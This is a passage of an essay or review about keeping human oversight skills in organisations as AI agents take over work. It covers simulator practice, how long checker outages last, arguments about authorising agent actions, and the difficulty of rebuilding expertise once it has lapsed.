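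People can also stay good at checking a job without doing all of it. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, in which doctors who trained by deliberate practice on simulators did better at specific skills than those trained traditionally. A simulator can present a year's worth of rare faults in an afternoon, but it may not reproduce the variety of ordinary work, which teaches people what normal looks like.

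An organisation can reasonably let even a checking skill fade if it has another independent check or can safely stop work until the automated checker is running again. How long the failures last matters as much as how often they happen. A checker that fails for an hour every few days may be available for the same share of the year as one that fails for a month at a time. The shop could hold its software changes for an hour, but might lose customers if it held them for a month.

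Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that oversight skills need no special protection because people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The distinction seems fair, but it supports preserving the skills needed to authorise those actions, not every skill that an agent makes less necessary. They also reject the view that oversight will become obsolete once AI systems are better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people intend, arguing that this view depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If those advances come, the organisation will have paid for practice it did not need.

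Letting a needed skill lapse is hard to undo, because an organisation can retrain people only while somebody still knows the work well enough to teach it. The same experts are needed to choose the errors planted to test checkers and to decide which answers are right, so once they have left, the organisation can't easily find out what it has lost.
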